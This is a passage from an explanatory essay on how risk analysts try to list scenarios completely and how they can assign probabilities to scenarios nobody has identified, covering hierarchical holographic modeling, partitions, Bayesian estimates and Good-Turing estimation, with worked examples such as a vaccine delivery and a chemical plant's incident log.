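In the Kosovo case, officers compared health data for Serbia with data for other countries. Serbia had fewer hospital doctors and beds per 1,000 people than Croatia, and higher infant mortality. The officers inferred that refugees might arrive in poor health and need a wide range of medical supplies. Using the model led them to a useful question, but "health care" is a subject rather than a scenario, because it has no initiating event or end state. The figure of 265 is therefore the number of subjects the planners considered, each of which could contain many scenarios.

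A filter that judges subtopics one at a time can also discard most of the risk. Suppose each of the 15 survivors has a 1% chance per year of causing one death, and each of the 250 discarded subtopics has a 0.1% chance. Every survivor is ten times as dangerous as any discarded subtopic. But the survivors together account for an expected 0.15 deaths a year, and the discarded subtopics for 0.25. (These figures are only illustrative.)

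### Filtering by the user's responsibilities

Phase 2 can remove a scenario that falls outside the decision-maker's responsibilities, however likely or harmful it is. In the Virginia example, a senior official doesn't need to consider minor collisions or the daily maintenance schedule. The team kept scenarios with a high social impact, a high cost and a need for several agencies to respond together. These criteria removed most scenarios about the transport department's own organisation, except those about leadership, management and long-term maintenance.

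This is a sensible way to prepare one official's list of priorities, but the result can be complete only for that official. If $S$ is the set of all risk scenarios and $D_u$ is the part for which user $u$ is responsible, this user sees only $S \cap D_u$. Even if every user draws up a list, the lists together cover $S$ only when each scenario is somebody's responsibility. The water utility might filter out the new chemical in the river because it leaves the river to the environmental regulator, while the regulator filters it out because it leaves drinking water to the utility. This could realistically happen in transport too, where the Virginia team notes that no single organisation controls all of the infrastructure.

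A user's responsibilities can also affect how severe a scenario appears. The team rated the power-facility bombing as a "partial failure", apparently because it considered only the effect on traffic signals. A hospital that loses its electricity would rate the same bombing as much more severe. If every agency used the road department's rating, they could all underestimate the scenario.

Minor scenarios may also matter as parts of larger ones. A shift without a trained operator is a routine staffing problem unless the chlorine runs out that night. If a senior official's list no longer includes the staffing problem, people using it probably won't notice the combination. The Virginia case studies concentrated on one scenario at a time, and the team recommended that later work study simultaneous failures.

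Phase 7 partly addresses these problems by bringing the discarded scenarios back to test the chosen measures. For example, an analyst might find that a new automatic chlorine supply works only when a trained operator is present. But phase 7 can't bring back a scenario that was never in the HHM. The Virginia team's worked example also covers phases 7 and 8 in a single sentence. Haimes and colleagues describe filtering as "a precursor to, rather than a substitute for" considering all the risk scenarios. On this view, any claim of completeness must rest on the full list, so analysts need to keep it after choosing their priorities.

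### What the applications found

The Virginia team applied the method to a traffic management centre, a major bridge, a pair of bridge-tunnels and two road interchanges. It found that terrorism or natural hazards could cause a catastrophe at every site, but listed computer attacks as critical only for the traffic management centre. The critical risks for the tunnels also included insufficient or late funding for rare spare parts, such as those for the ventilation fans, a risk that an engineer looking only at the structure could easily have missed.

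To find deliberate attacks, the team asked how someone could make the system fail, which is also the central question of AFD. One answer was to drive a truck with a hazardous load into a tunnel as a weapon. In this scenario the truck and the tunnel both work as designed, as the gun does in Ungvari's example of the school shooting. A perspective devoted to deliberate harm can therefore reveal scenarios without a malfunction, if the analysts think to include it.

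HHM can also reveal what a team doesn't know. Haimes, Lambert and colleagues (1995), in *Hierarchical holographic modeling for risk identification in complex systems*, applied it to the purchase of a large database system to examine how well the analysts and programme managers understood the risks and where their understanding had gaps. Even an incomplete model is useful for this, because a single box that nobody can explain gives the team something to investigate.

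These cases are good evidence that HHM helps people find scenarios, but they don't measure its coverage, the share of the real risk that falls inside the listed scenarios. Neither Haimes's account of Kosovo nor the Virginia study compares its list with an independent one or with what later went wrong. Another team could have chosen different perspectives and listed different scenarios for the same system. This possibility led Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) to refine the definition of risk in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, a journal article with almost the same title as the book chapter.

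## What does dividing the scenario space into classes achieve?

An engineer using FMEA on the rooftop water tank finds the switch that sticks in the "off" position, while a HAZOP team finds the leaking valve that lets water run back down the pipe. If each list lacks the other's scenario, the same tank has two different risks under Kaplan and Garrick's definition, because they define risk partly by the set of scenarios. Kaplan and colleagues raised this puzzle in their 2001 article, after noticing through HHM how much the lists can differ. They considered it harmless in practice but "a bit awkward conceptually".

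As a remedy, they suggest that each problem has a "true" set of risk scenarios, "native to the problem at hand", which stays the same whichever method an analyst uses. This set, rather than the analyst's list, defines the risk, and a list from FMEA, HAZOP or HHM only approximates it. According to UCLA's *The Starr/Garrick Special Symposium on Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2001), at the time risk analysts were refining the triplet definition mainly to make it more rigorous.

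Let $T$ be the true set of scenarios and $C_1, \ldots, C_N$ the classes on a list. The list can approximate $T$ poorly because some scenarios in $T$ lie outside every class, which leaves a gap, or because one class contains scenarios with very different damage, which makes the list too coarse. Kaplan and Garrick's smooth risk curve is meant to deal with coarseness, but it doesn't help with a gap, because the analyst draws it from the listed scenarios alone.

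The remedy gives a clear meaning to the statement that a scenario is missing. If risk is defined by $T$, an engineer who learns about the leaking valve has corrected a mistake about the risk, whereas if risk is the set of scenarios "we can think of", the engineer has changed the risk itself.

### Why list classes instead of single scenarios?

Dividing the scenario space into classes lets a finite list account for infinitely many scenarios, which answers part of the imaginary critic's complaint about the Reactor Safety Study. Suppose a crack in a pipe can have any length up to 10 millimetres. If the length varies continuously, the probability of any exact length is zero, so even a list of a million exact lengths has a total probability of zero. The range from 3 to 5 millimetres can have a positive probability, and five ranges of that width cover every possible crack.

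In their review *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018) found no consensus on what makes a set of scenarios comprehensive. According to the presentation *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, the answer depends on what "scenario" means. If a scenario is one combination of assumptions about how the repository will evolve, a set of scenarios can only be representative. If it is instead an event in a probability space, which is a class in the sense used here, analysts can estimate bounds on the risk.

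For a list of classes to replace the true set in a calculation, it must be finite and form a partition:

$$C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \cdots \cup C_N = T, \qquad C_i \cap C_j = \varnothing \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

The first equation rules out gaps, and the second rules out counting a scenario twice. The scenarios within a class should also cause similar damage, since a single damage value has to represent them all.

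Haimes relaxes the second equation when he restates the 2001 argument in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He writes that HHM "divides the continuum but does not necessarily partition it", and that overlaps matter only when analysts add up likelihoods. For a team that only wants to find scenarios, avoiding overlaps is "a preference rather than a necessity". This is right, but the exemption is narrow, because calculating the average loss or any point on a risk curve requires adding up likelihoods. A team that starts with overlapping classes has to separate them first.

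### A delivery of vaccine

Suppose a clinic orders a batch of vaccine for the next morning. Success requires three things:

- $A_1$: the supplier sends the right vaccine.
- $A_2$: the delivery van keeps it between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius.
- $A_3$: the clinic's refrigerator keeps it between 2 and 8 degrees overnight.

As with the boxes of an HHM, the failed deliveries are the union $A_1^c \cup A_2^c \cup A_3^c$, where $A_i^c$ contains the deliveries in which $A_i$ fails.

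Suppose the failures are independent and have probabilities 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. (These and the other figures for the clinic are only illustrative.) The probabilities add up to 0.10, which is slightly too high because the sum counts a delivery twice if both the van and the refrigerator fail. The chance that all three conditions hold is $0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 = 0.9031$, so the true chance of failure is 0.0969.

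To get classes that don't overlap, the analyst can sort each failed delivery by the first condition that fails. The supplier's class keeps its probability of 0.02. A delivery goes into the van's class only if the supplier sent the right vaccine, which gives $0.98 \times 0.03 = 0.0294$. A delivery goes into the refrigerator's class only if the other two conditions held, which gives $0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. The three probabilities add up to the right total.

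| Condition | Chance that it fails | Chance that it is the first to fail | The same, checking in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier sends the right vaccine | 0.02 | 0.0200 | 0.0184 |
| Van keeps it at 2 to 8 degrees | 0.03 | 0.0294 | 0.0285 |
| Refrigerator keeps it at 2 to 8 degrees | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.0969 | 0.0969 |

The last column shows that the total doesn't depend on the order of checking, but the individual classes do. The differences are small here because the failures are independent and rarely coincide. Suppose instead that one careless technician maintains both thermostats, and that the refrigerator fails every time the van does. If the analyst checks the refrigerator first, the van's class is empty, and a reader would conclude that the van is harmless. The partition still gives the correct total, but it doesn't reliably show what needs repair.

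### What finer classes gain and cost

The analyst could split the van's class according to whether anybody notices the problem. Suppose the class's probability of 0.0294 is made up of 0.0284 for scenarios in which the driver notices and 0.001 for those in which nobody does. If the driver notices, the clinic loses a batch worth 2,000 dollars. If nobody notices, nurses inject a vaccine that doesn't work, and finding and revaccinating the patients costs 500,000 dollars. Treated as one class, these scenarios have an average loss of about 19,000 dollars, which none of them produces. The single class also hides the 0.1% chance of losing more than 100,000 dollars. Splitting it corrects the risk curve and shows that an alarm in the van may be worth buying.

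The number of classes grows quickly, however. Three conditions that can each hold or fail produce seven combinations with at least one failure. Ten conditions produce 1,023, and 20 produce more than a million. Each class needs its own likelihood, and as the classes multiply, there is less data for each. All three conditions fail together with a probability of 0.00003, or about once in 33,000 deliveries. No clinic could estimate this by counting, so the figure depends entirely on the assumption that the conditions fail independently, and it would be badly wrong in the case of the careless technician.

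Splitting a class also never adds a scenario to it. If $C$ divides into $C'$ and $C''$, then

$$C = C' \cup C'', \qquad P(C) = P(C') + P(C'')$$

Splitting classes produces a finer list that covers exactly the same scenarios as the coarser one. It therefore gives a better approximation to the part of $T$ already on the list, but does not add missing scenarios. Splitting may still help indirectly, because an analyst who has to name the ways a van can fail may think of one that the list omitted.

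### Classes that nobody has looked inside

Covering every possibility takes very little work, because negating a statement requires no knowledge of how it could be false. The clinic's analyst could replace all three conditions with "the vaccine works when the nurse injects it", and the negation of that sentence would cover every failure.

The van shows why this is not enough. Many vaccines are ruined by freezing as well as by heat, and an ice pack that touches the vials can freeze them. This scenario belongs to the van's class because the temperature drops below 2 degrees. But an analyst who has only thought about heat will get the class's probability of 0.03 from records of broken cooling units, so the figure will leave out freezing.

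If vials freeze in another 4% of deliveries, the van's chance of failure is really 0.07, and the chance that the delivery fails rises from 9.7% to 13.4%. The logic of the list wouldn't reveal this error, and the clinic wouldn't know to keep ice packs away from the vials. Someone has to recognise the scenario to get a realistic probability or to prevent the failure.

After the 2011 tsunami, Unit 1 at Fukushima lost its ability to remove heat from the reactor. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018), Kaplan's co-author in 1981, attributes this to people not fully understanding how the unit's valves would operate under degraded conditions. A class called "loss of cooling" would cover this accident, but defining the class does not tell anyone how the valves would operate.

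*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI systems, likewise describes the central limitation of current risk analysis as an inability to "populate the catastrophic event space", that is, to list the large-scale harms to which analysts might assign probabilities. It adds that people tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which is also why the clinic's analyst would overlook freezing.

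### Complete partitions by computer

In *The Holistic Risk Analysis and Modelling (HoRAM) method*, Colombo (2019) defines a partition as an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive alternatives whose probabilities add up to 1. He says that widely used methods, including FMECA (a variant of FMEA), HAZOP and fault trees, cannot guarantee a partition. He argues that people are bad at building partitions and should leave the job to an algorithm.

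Colombo objects that fault trees combine only failures. A fault tree for the clinic would include the van's cooling unit breaking down and the alarm staying silent, but it would leave out the mixed scenario in which the cooling unit breaks down and the alarm works. Colombo considers event trees the only traditional method that can produce a complete partition in theory, because they follow both successes and failures, though in practice somebody still has to draw every branch by hand.

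In HoRAM, the analyst first describes what the people, equipment and organisation do, partly with a Gantt chart, which shows activities as bars along a timeline. The analyst then chooses the "elective variables" and specifies how they depend on one another. An algorithm generates the scenarios, and the analyst assigns consequences to them. The method then ranks the system's functions by how much each contributes to the total risk.

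Dividing the scenario space into classes deals with FMEA's weakness in finding combinations of failures. A computer can go through all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 yes-or-no conditions, including those an analyst might skip out of boredom or because they seem too unlikely. It could also account for a careless technician who causes both thermostats to fail, as long as the analyst has specified that they can fail together.

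But the partition is complete only for the variables that the analyst enters. If the clinic's analyst forgets the refrigerator, the algorithm produces four combinations of the two remaining conditions. Their probabilities also add up to 1:

$$0.9506 + 0.0194 + 0.0294 + 0.0006 = 1$$

Colombo treats the sum of the probabilities as an indicator of completeness. It can show that the algorithm has dropped a combination, but not that the analyst has left out a variable. He defines the elective variables as those strictly needed to describe the system for the decision at hand. This is sensible, but an analyst must already know what could affect the outcome to apply it. Colombo's claim that HoRAM reveals all the ways a system might develop "and not just a part of them" is therefore true of the model, but may not hold for the system itself.

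He also asks analysts to choose functions at the same level of detail, which is good advice for any list. Suppose the clinic's analyst splits the refrigerator's 0.0475 into five equally likely causes but leaves the other classes whole. Each cause has a probability of 0.0095, so all five rank below the van and the supplier, even though the refrigerator is still the most likely source of failure.

### Partitions in decision theory

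Decision theorists obtain a partition differently. In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, a *state* specifies everything uncertain that affects the outcome and that the decision-maker cannot control. An *event* is a set of states, and an *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, show how Kaplan and Garrick's triplets fit this framework. Each scenario corresponds to an event, namely all the states in which an act $f$ leads to the same consequence $x$. With $\Omega$ for the set of all states, the scenario for $x$ is

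$$f^{-1}(x) = \{\, s \in \Omega : f(s) = x \,\}$$

An act is defined as a function that gives every state exactly one consequence. Grouping states by consequence therefore produces classes that do not overlap or leave out a state.

One of their examples is the decision whether to license a nuclear power plant. If the plant is licensed and works properly, society gains a benefit $a$. If it fails, society also suffers a large loss $c$, for a net benefit of $a - c$. Without a licence, society gets another benefit $b$. Licensing the plant divides the states into two classes, "failure" and "safe". Refusing the licence puts every state into a single class, because the consequence is always $b$. The right way to divide the states therefore depends on the act. The class "failure" also covers every way the plant can go wrong without describing any of them.

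Grouping states by consequence is convenient for choosing between acts but less useful for improving them. If the wrong vaccine and a broken cooling unit both cost the clinic 2,000 dollars, they belong to the same class. The clinic can still compare two suppliers by their overall risk, but it can't tell from the class whether to check its order forms or repair the van. Kaplan's scenario trees separate these causes, even when their branches lead to the same end state.

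The framework also takes $\Omega$ as given. Kaplan observes that decision theory is about choosing the best of a given set of options and "says nothing about how we get those options in the first place". It doesn't explain how we get the states either. If $\Omega$ omits the states in which the vaccine freezes, $f$ is still a function and its classes still partition $\Omega$. A decision theorist can therefore require a partition and still have no way to check that $\Omega$ contains everything that could happen.

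### Does a "true" set exist?

The 2001 remedy depends on the true set of scenarios being real enough for a list to approximate it. The best argument that it is real is that people can be wrong about what might happen. The rattlesnake was in the mailbox whether or not the man knew about it, and the valves at the chemical plant were dangerous before anyone realised. If sets of scenarios exist only in people's heads, it is hard to say what these people were wrong about.

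But the remedy is hard to reconcile with the claim that risk is relative to the observer. Kaplan and Garrick, who helped propose the remedy, had made that claim 20 years earlier. They rejected the idea of an absolute risk, which they said always turns out to be "somebody else's perceived risk". On this view, the "true" set of scenarios is just a better-informed person's list. Someone who knows about the snake has a better list than the man does, but may not know about a wasps' nest under the lid.

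The two positions are compatible if only the likelihoods depend on the observer. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a frequency, which is a measurable fact about the world, from a probability, which expresses someone's state of knowledge. They could treat the set of scenarios, like a frequency, as a fact about the world. The man and the onlooker would then face the same true set, but the man would have a poor approximation to it and would assign no probability to the snake.

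This works only if it is clear what "can happen" means. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (2026), James Derbyshire, who studies scenario planning, writes that an analyst must work from the knowledge available at the time, which is only part of the relevant knowledge that would emerge "over infinite time". One could define the true set as the scenarios that an observer with all of that knowledge would list.

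But knowledge removes scenarios as well as adding them. Someone who looks into the mailbox and finds it empty will cross the snake off the list. An observer who knew every fact about the mailbox, the snake and the man might predict exactly what would happen, leaving only one scenario. The true set must contain more than one scenario, or there would be no uncertainty to analyse. Somebody must decide which facts are fixed and which can vary before the set has definite members. For the clinic, the van's design might be fixed while the weather and the driver's attention vary.

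The true set also depends on how the analyst words $S_0$. If $A_2$ were only that the van keeps the vaccine below 8 degrees, a delivery in which the vials froze would count as a success, and the set would not include freezing. One can reply that the wording is part of the problem, so analysts with different versions of $S_0$ are solving different problems. This is consistent, but it causes trouble for HHM, because *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* uses the HHM diagram as the description of $S_0$. Two teams that choose different perspectives and draw different diagrams have therefore described success differently, and may have different true sets. Anyone who says that both teams are approximating the same set has to assume that they share an idea of success that neither diagram fully expresses.

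The system's boundary raises a similar problem. Garrick says that a complete risk assessment of a nuclear plant should include the effects of other reactors on the site, failures in the power and communication networks, and whether emergency workers can reach the plant. An analyst who draws the boundary around one reactor could leave out a blocked road, while one who uses Garrick's boundary would include it in scenarios where the plant needs outside help. Neither analyst has made a logical mistake, but they are approximating different sets of scenarios.

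The true set is therefore independent of the method, as the 2001 article requires, but only after someone has fixed the description of success, the boundary, the harms that count and the facts taken as given. Kaplan treats probability similarly, quoting the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a probability is objective in the sense that two beings with the same background knowledge must assign the same one. Unlike such a probability, the true set also depends on facts that perhaps nobody knows. If two analysts agree on the whole description of the delivery but have never heard that freezing ruins vaccines, freezing still belongs in their true set.

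Under these conditions, the analysts can test any proposed scenario by asking whether it departs from $S_0$, whether it is physically possible given the fixed facts, and whether it ends in one of the harms that count. A nurse who mentions the ice pack can show that the list has a gap, or that an existing class needs a higher probability. But the analysts have no procedure for generating every scenario that would pass the test, so they can't measure how far their list is from the true set.

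## How can scenarios that nobody has identified be given a probability?

Kaplan and Garrick imagined a critic who would never trust a list of scenarios, and they offered two replies. They argued that unlisted scenarios give no reason to prefer one option to another, because every option has them. They also proposed putting all unlisted scenarios into one extra class and estimating its probability like that of any other class. In 2018 Garrick still named incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis "that stands out over all others".

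### Familiar and unfamiliar options

When two options both have unlisted scenarios, one option's list can still be less complete than the other's. Let $k_a$ and $k_b$ be the options' listed risks, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ the risks from their unlisted scenarios. The safer option has the smaller total, $k + u$. Comparing only $k_a$ and $k_b$ can lead to the wrong choice if $u_a$ and $u_b$ differ by more than the listed risks do.

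In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a paper funded by NASA, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett use mainly the history of space launches to estimate the combined size of the risks nobody knew about and those whose importance people had not understood. They express this total as a multiple of the known risk. The multiple is 0 for systems with at least 125 cycles of operation and a risk that has levelled off. For new systems, it ranges from about 1, when developers have time and use familiar technology, up to 9, when they work under extreme time pressure with new technology. A multiple of 4 is typical of complex systems with little or no operating experience.

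Suppose a space agency can launch a crew on an old rocket, with a calculated 1 in 100 chance of losing them, or on a new rocket, with a calculated chance of 1 in 200. (These chances are only illustrative.) If unlisted scenarios add 0 times the calculated risk to the old rocket and 4 times to the new one, the old rocket stays at 1 in 100, but the new one rises to 5 in 200, or 1 in 40. Allowing for unlisted scenarios can therefore count against one option in particular and reverse the ranking.

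These multiples are rough because, as Benjamin and colleagues note, other analysts derived significantly different early failure rates from the same launch records. The multiples also include the effect of known scenarios whose likelihood was underestimated, which is a different error from leaving a scenario off the list. Before the two Space Shuttle disasters, engineers knew that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers. Still, unknown and underestimated scenarios both tend to be discovered through use, so the unfamiliar option will usually have the larger gap. Kaplan and Garrick's reply works only against a critic who assumes that the alternative to reactors has no unlisted scenarios.

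### A class for everything else

Their other reply adds one class, $s_{N+1}$, for every scenario not otherwise listed:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N+1$$

This residual category makes the set "logically complete". Kaplan and Garrick concede that it looks like a trick, but argue that it improves the discussion because the critic and the analyst can stop arguing about whether to worry and ask what probability the category should have and what evidence bears on it. Kaplan and Garrick say that one piece of evidence is always available, which is that no scenario in the category has ever occurred, since the analysts would otherwise have listed it.

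To turn this evidence into a number, they use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. If $\phi$ is the frequency of the class in events per year and $E$ is the evidence, then

$$p(\phi \mid E) = \frac{p(\phi)\, p(E \mid \phi)}{p(E)}$$

The prior, $p(\phi)$, is what the analyst believed about the frequency beforehand. The likelihood, $p(E \mid \phi)$, is the chance of seeing this evidence if the frequency is $\phi$. The posterior, $p(\phi \mid E)$, is the product of the prior and the likelihood, divided by $p(E)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

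To estimate the probability of an ordinary scenario, such as a turbine shutting down unexpectedly, Kaplan and Garrick combine general engineering knowledge, the record of the plant in question and the records of similar plants. For the residual category, which holds the scenarios nobody has identified, both kinds of record contain zero occurrences. The rest of the estimate must come from general knowledge, and it is hard to know much about scenarios that nobody has described.

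### Zero events in 1,000 years

Analysts often express the prior as a gamma distribution, which has a shape $a$ and a rate $b$. Roughly speaking, it gives the analyst's beliefs the same weight as a record of $a$ events in $b$ years. If events happen independently at a constant frequency, then after $k$ events in $T$ years the posterior is another gamma distribution, with shape $a + k$ and rate $b + T$. Its mean is

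$$\frac{a + k}{b + T}$$

Training slides from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission use this method to estimate how often a plant loses its outside power supply. The prior, which represents the whole industry, has a shape of 1.58 and a rate of 43.96 years, so its mean is 0.036 events a year. The plant had one event in 9.2 years, which raises the mean to $2.58 / 53.16 = 0.049$. A somewhat different prior would also have given a sensible answer.

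Suppose that a group of plants has run for 1,000 years in total without an event from the residual category. The likelihood of this is $e^{-1000\phi}$. The table shows the result for three priors: a flat one that treats all frequencies alike, the Jeffreys prior (a common default when analysts know little), and one for an analyst who already thinks such events are very rare.

| Prior | Shape | Rate (years) | Mean after zero events in 1,000 years | 95% upper bound |
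|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0 | 0.001 a year | 0.0030 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0005 a year | 0.0019 |
| Very rare | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.000045 a year | 0.00017 |

All three analysts have the same evidence, but the highest mean is 22 times the lowest. The third analyst started with a mean of 0.00005, or one event in 20,000 years, and 1,000 years without an event only changed this to one in 22,000. The result therefore depends mostly on the prior. The gap narrows slowly as more years pass without an event. After 10,000 such years, the flat prior would still give a mean four times as high as the third analyst's prior.

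Physicists have a similar problem when a detector registers nothing. Semkow (2023) found no acceptable way to treat a zero count in classical statistics and compared several Bayesian priors instead. He preferred a maximum-entropy prior, which had the smallest bias and the lowest risk of these. But a physicist knows what the detector is meant to register and how it would have recorded an event, and risk analysts don't have this knowledge for the residual category.

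### Why the count is always zero

Suppose four accidents that nobody had thought of happened during the 1,000 years, and after each one the analysts described it and gave it its own line. The residual category still contains no events, because the analysts moved each one from it to the list.

The zero is therefore built into the definition of the class. Whatever the true frequency of surprises, the count will be zero, so the evidence has a probability of 1:

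$$p(E \mid \phi) = 1 \ \text{ for every } \phi, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p(\phi \mid E) = p(\phi)$$

Bayes' theorem then leaves the prior unchanged. The likelihood $e^{-1000\phi}$ would be correct only if somebody had fixed the class's membership before the 1,000 years began.

Using the wrong likelihood can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose there are 1,000 unlisted scenarios, each with a frequency of 4 in a million years. Together they have a frequency of 0.004 a year, so about four should occur in 1,000 years. Adding those four to the list leaves 996 unlisted scenarios with a total frequency of 0.00398 a year. An analyst who uses a flat prior and a count of zero will report a mean of 0.001 and an upper bound of 0.003, both too low.

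One could defend Kaplan and Garrick by pointing out that the remaining 996 scenarios haven't occurred, which is some evidence that each is rare. A scenario that happens every ten years would almost certainly have occurred by now, so the class probably doesn't contain one. But the frequency of the class also depends on how many scenarios it contains, and their absence from the record gives little information about their number.

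A better method is to fix the list at a certain date and count the later events that are not on it. Benjamin and colleagues provide such a count for nuclear power. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents. They attribute only the Fukushima accident to a known risk. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a deficiency that the Reactor Safety Study had not included in its estimate. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators took actions that existing analyses did not cover.

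With two surprises and a flat prior, the mean is $3 / 15{,}080$, or about 0.0002 per reactor-year. If both accidents were first added to the list of identified scenarios, the mean would be $1 / 15{,}080$, or about 0.00007. Even the higher figure is rough, because the total includes reactor-years from before the study, and the study was about American reactors, not Soviet ones. It may also be too high for today's plants, since engineers usually remove the cause of an accident once they know it. In the launch programmes that Benjamin and colleagues examined, such fixes roughly halved the chance of a loss with every 40 flights.

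For a new system, analysts can estimate the probability of the residual category, the scenarios nobody has identified, from the surprises that similar systems have had. They multiply the new system's listed risk by a number based on those surprises. If the listed risk is 1 in 200 and the multiple is 4, the residual category gets a probability of 4 in 200. Benjamin and colleagues justify multiplying by the listed risk by arguing that a measure against one danger often protects against others. For example, after foam destroyed the shuttle Columbia, NASA began to inspect the orbiter's surface in space, which also reveals damage from small meteoroids.

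However, multiplying lowers the estimate for the residual category when an analyst forgets a scenario, even though the category then contains more. If the forgotten scenario would have made up half of the listed risk, the listed risk falls to 1 in 400 and the residual estimate falls to 4 in 400. Benjamin and colleagues therefore restrict the multiples to assessments that don't knowingly leave out important sources of risk, so an analyst needs a fairly complete list before estimating what is missing from it.

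### A probability without a consequence

A good estimate of $p_{N+1}$ still leaves the triplet incomplete, because the residual category also needs a consequence, $x_{N+1}$. Kaplan and Garrick include $x_{N+1}$ in their formula but explain only how to estimate the category's frequency. An undescribed class of scenarios could contain anything from a broken window to the loss of a city. Kaplan and Garrick allow analysts to express uncertainty about damage as a probability distribution, so an analyst could give "other" a very wide one, but the fact that nothing in the class has happened would not help to choose it.

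For the house in the first table, suppose that "any other loss" has a probability of 0.1% a year, and that no loss can exceed 400,000 dollars. The new line adds between 0 and 400 dollars to the average annual loss of 550 dollars. The chance of losing more than 50,000 dollars, which was 0.05%, is now between 0.05% and 0.15%. So the household can't tell whether its chance of ruin has tripled, even though it knows the exact probability of the new line.

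The maximum loss at least keeps these ranges finite. The Reactor Safety Study relied on a similar limit in its reply about sabotage. But many systems have no obvious maximum loss, and a homeowner may also be liable for injuries to other people.

Analysts can avoid the problem by dividing the residual category by end state. "Loss of the crew from any unlisted cause" has a clear consequence, although nobody has described the causes. Benjamin and colleagues can compare known and unknown risks because the accidents in their data all end in the loss of a crew or vehicle, or in a core melt. But each class still needs its own probability, and a harm that nobody has named can't serve as an end state. This also leaves open whether a class without a description can have a probability.

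### Learning from past surprises

A zoologist on an unexplored island faces a similar difficulty. Every species she hasn't seen has a count of zero, so she can't use those counts to estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. Statisticians estimate this probability from the species she has seen only once.

Good (1953), in *The population frequencies of species*, published the method and credited Alan Turing with its basic formula. The two had worked together on codebreaking in the Second World War. According to the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), they were trying to guess where in a large book a password came from, and each word had only a tiny chance of being the right one. If $f_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once among $n$ observations, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is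 of a new type is

$$\hat{P}_{\text{new}} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a chemical plant has a log of 100 incidents, which the safety manager has sorted into 23 types. Three types are common, with 20, 23 and 26 incidents. Three types have occurred three times each, five have occurred twice, and twelve have occurred once. The chance that the next incident is of a new type is about $12/100$, or 12%.

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, derive the formula by leaving out one observation at a time. If the manager removes an incident from the log and its type doesn't appear among the other 99, that incident would have surprised anyone who knew only those 99. This is true only of the twelve incidents whose types occurred once, so the manager estimates a 12 in 100 chance that the next incident will be of a new type. Unlike the count for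 the residual category, this estimate goes up when a new type of incident occurs.

The estimate is fairly crude for a log of this size. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that its expected squared error is at most $5/(n-2)$, however many types there are, and cite a sharper limit of $1/n$. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst case between $0.6080/n$ and $0.6179/n$. For 100 incidents, the worst case is a typical error of about 8 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 4% or 20%. The plant would need a log of about 61 million incidents to guarantee a typical error of 1 in 10,000.

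Small probabilities are also hard to estimate accurately. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that the ratio between the estimate and the true value need not approach 1 as the data grow, unless the distribution of types meets further conditions. If each of the twelve rare types had occurred twice, the estimate would be zero, but it would be rash to conclude that no new types could occur at the plant.

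An upper bound is more useful in such a case. If a particular event is absent from $n$ observations, its probability is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as the flat prior's bound of 0.003. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) describes how to extend the bound to $k$ absent events at once, by widening it to $-\ln(0.05/k)/n$. With 1,000 observations, the bound is 0.003 for one event and 0.0076 for each of 100 events. But the analyst has to know $k$, and the bounds for the 100 events still allow a total probability of up to 0.76.

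### How many surprises are still to come?

A manager planning next year's safety budget may want to know how many new types of incident to expect, which the Good-Turing estimate doesn't give directly. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) traces this question to the naturalist Alexander Corbet. After two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya in the early 1940s, Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would produce. This number differs from the total number of species, since a short trip might miss most of them.

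The usual answer is the Good-Toulmin estimator. If $f_j$ is the number of types seen exactly $j$ times, and the new period is $r$ times as long as the old one, the expected number of new types is

$$r f_1 - r^2 f_2 + r^3 f_3 - r^4 f_4 + \cdots$$

For the next 50 incidents at the plant, $r$ is 0.5 and the estimate is $6 - 1.25 + 0.375$, or about five new types. For the next 300, $r$ is 3, the type that has occurred 26 times contributes $-3^{26}$, and the estimate is about minus 2.45 trillion new types.

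The formula is therefore useful only for periods up to about as long as the record. Eriksson proposes a more stable estimator for somewhat longer periods, but for much longer ones he assumes, as earlier authors did, that the frequencies of rare types follow a power law. A plant with ten years of records can estimate its surprises for the next few years, but a forecast for the next century depends mostly on this assumption.

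### Testing software and vehicles

Software testing suits these methods because a computer can produce very many observations. A fuzzer is a program that feeds generated inputs into another program to try to make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and the path it takes through the program as its species. If the fuzzer has found no bugs and any bug would count as a new species, the chance that the next input reveals a bug is at most the chance that it belongs to a new species. Böhme tested the estimators on six programs for a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found that their bias was reasonably low.

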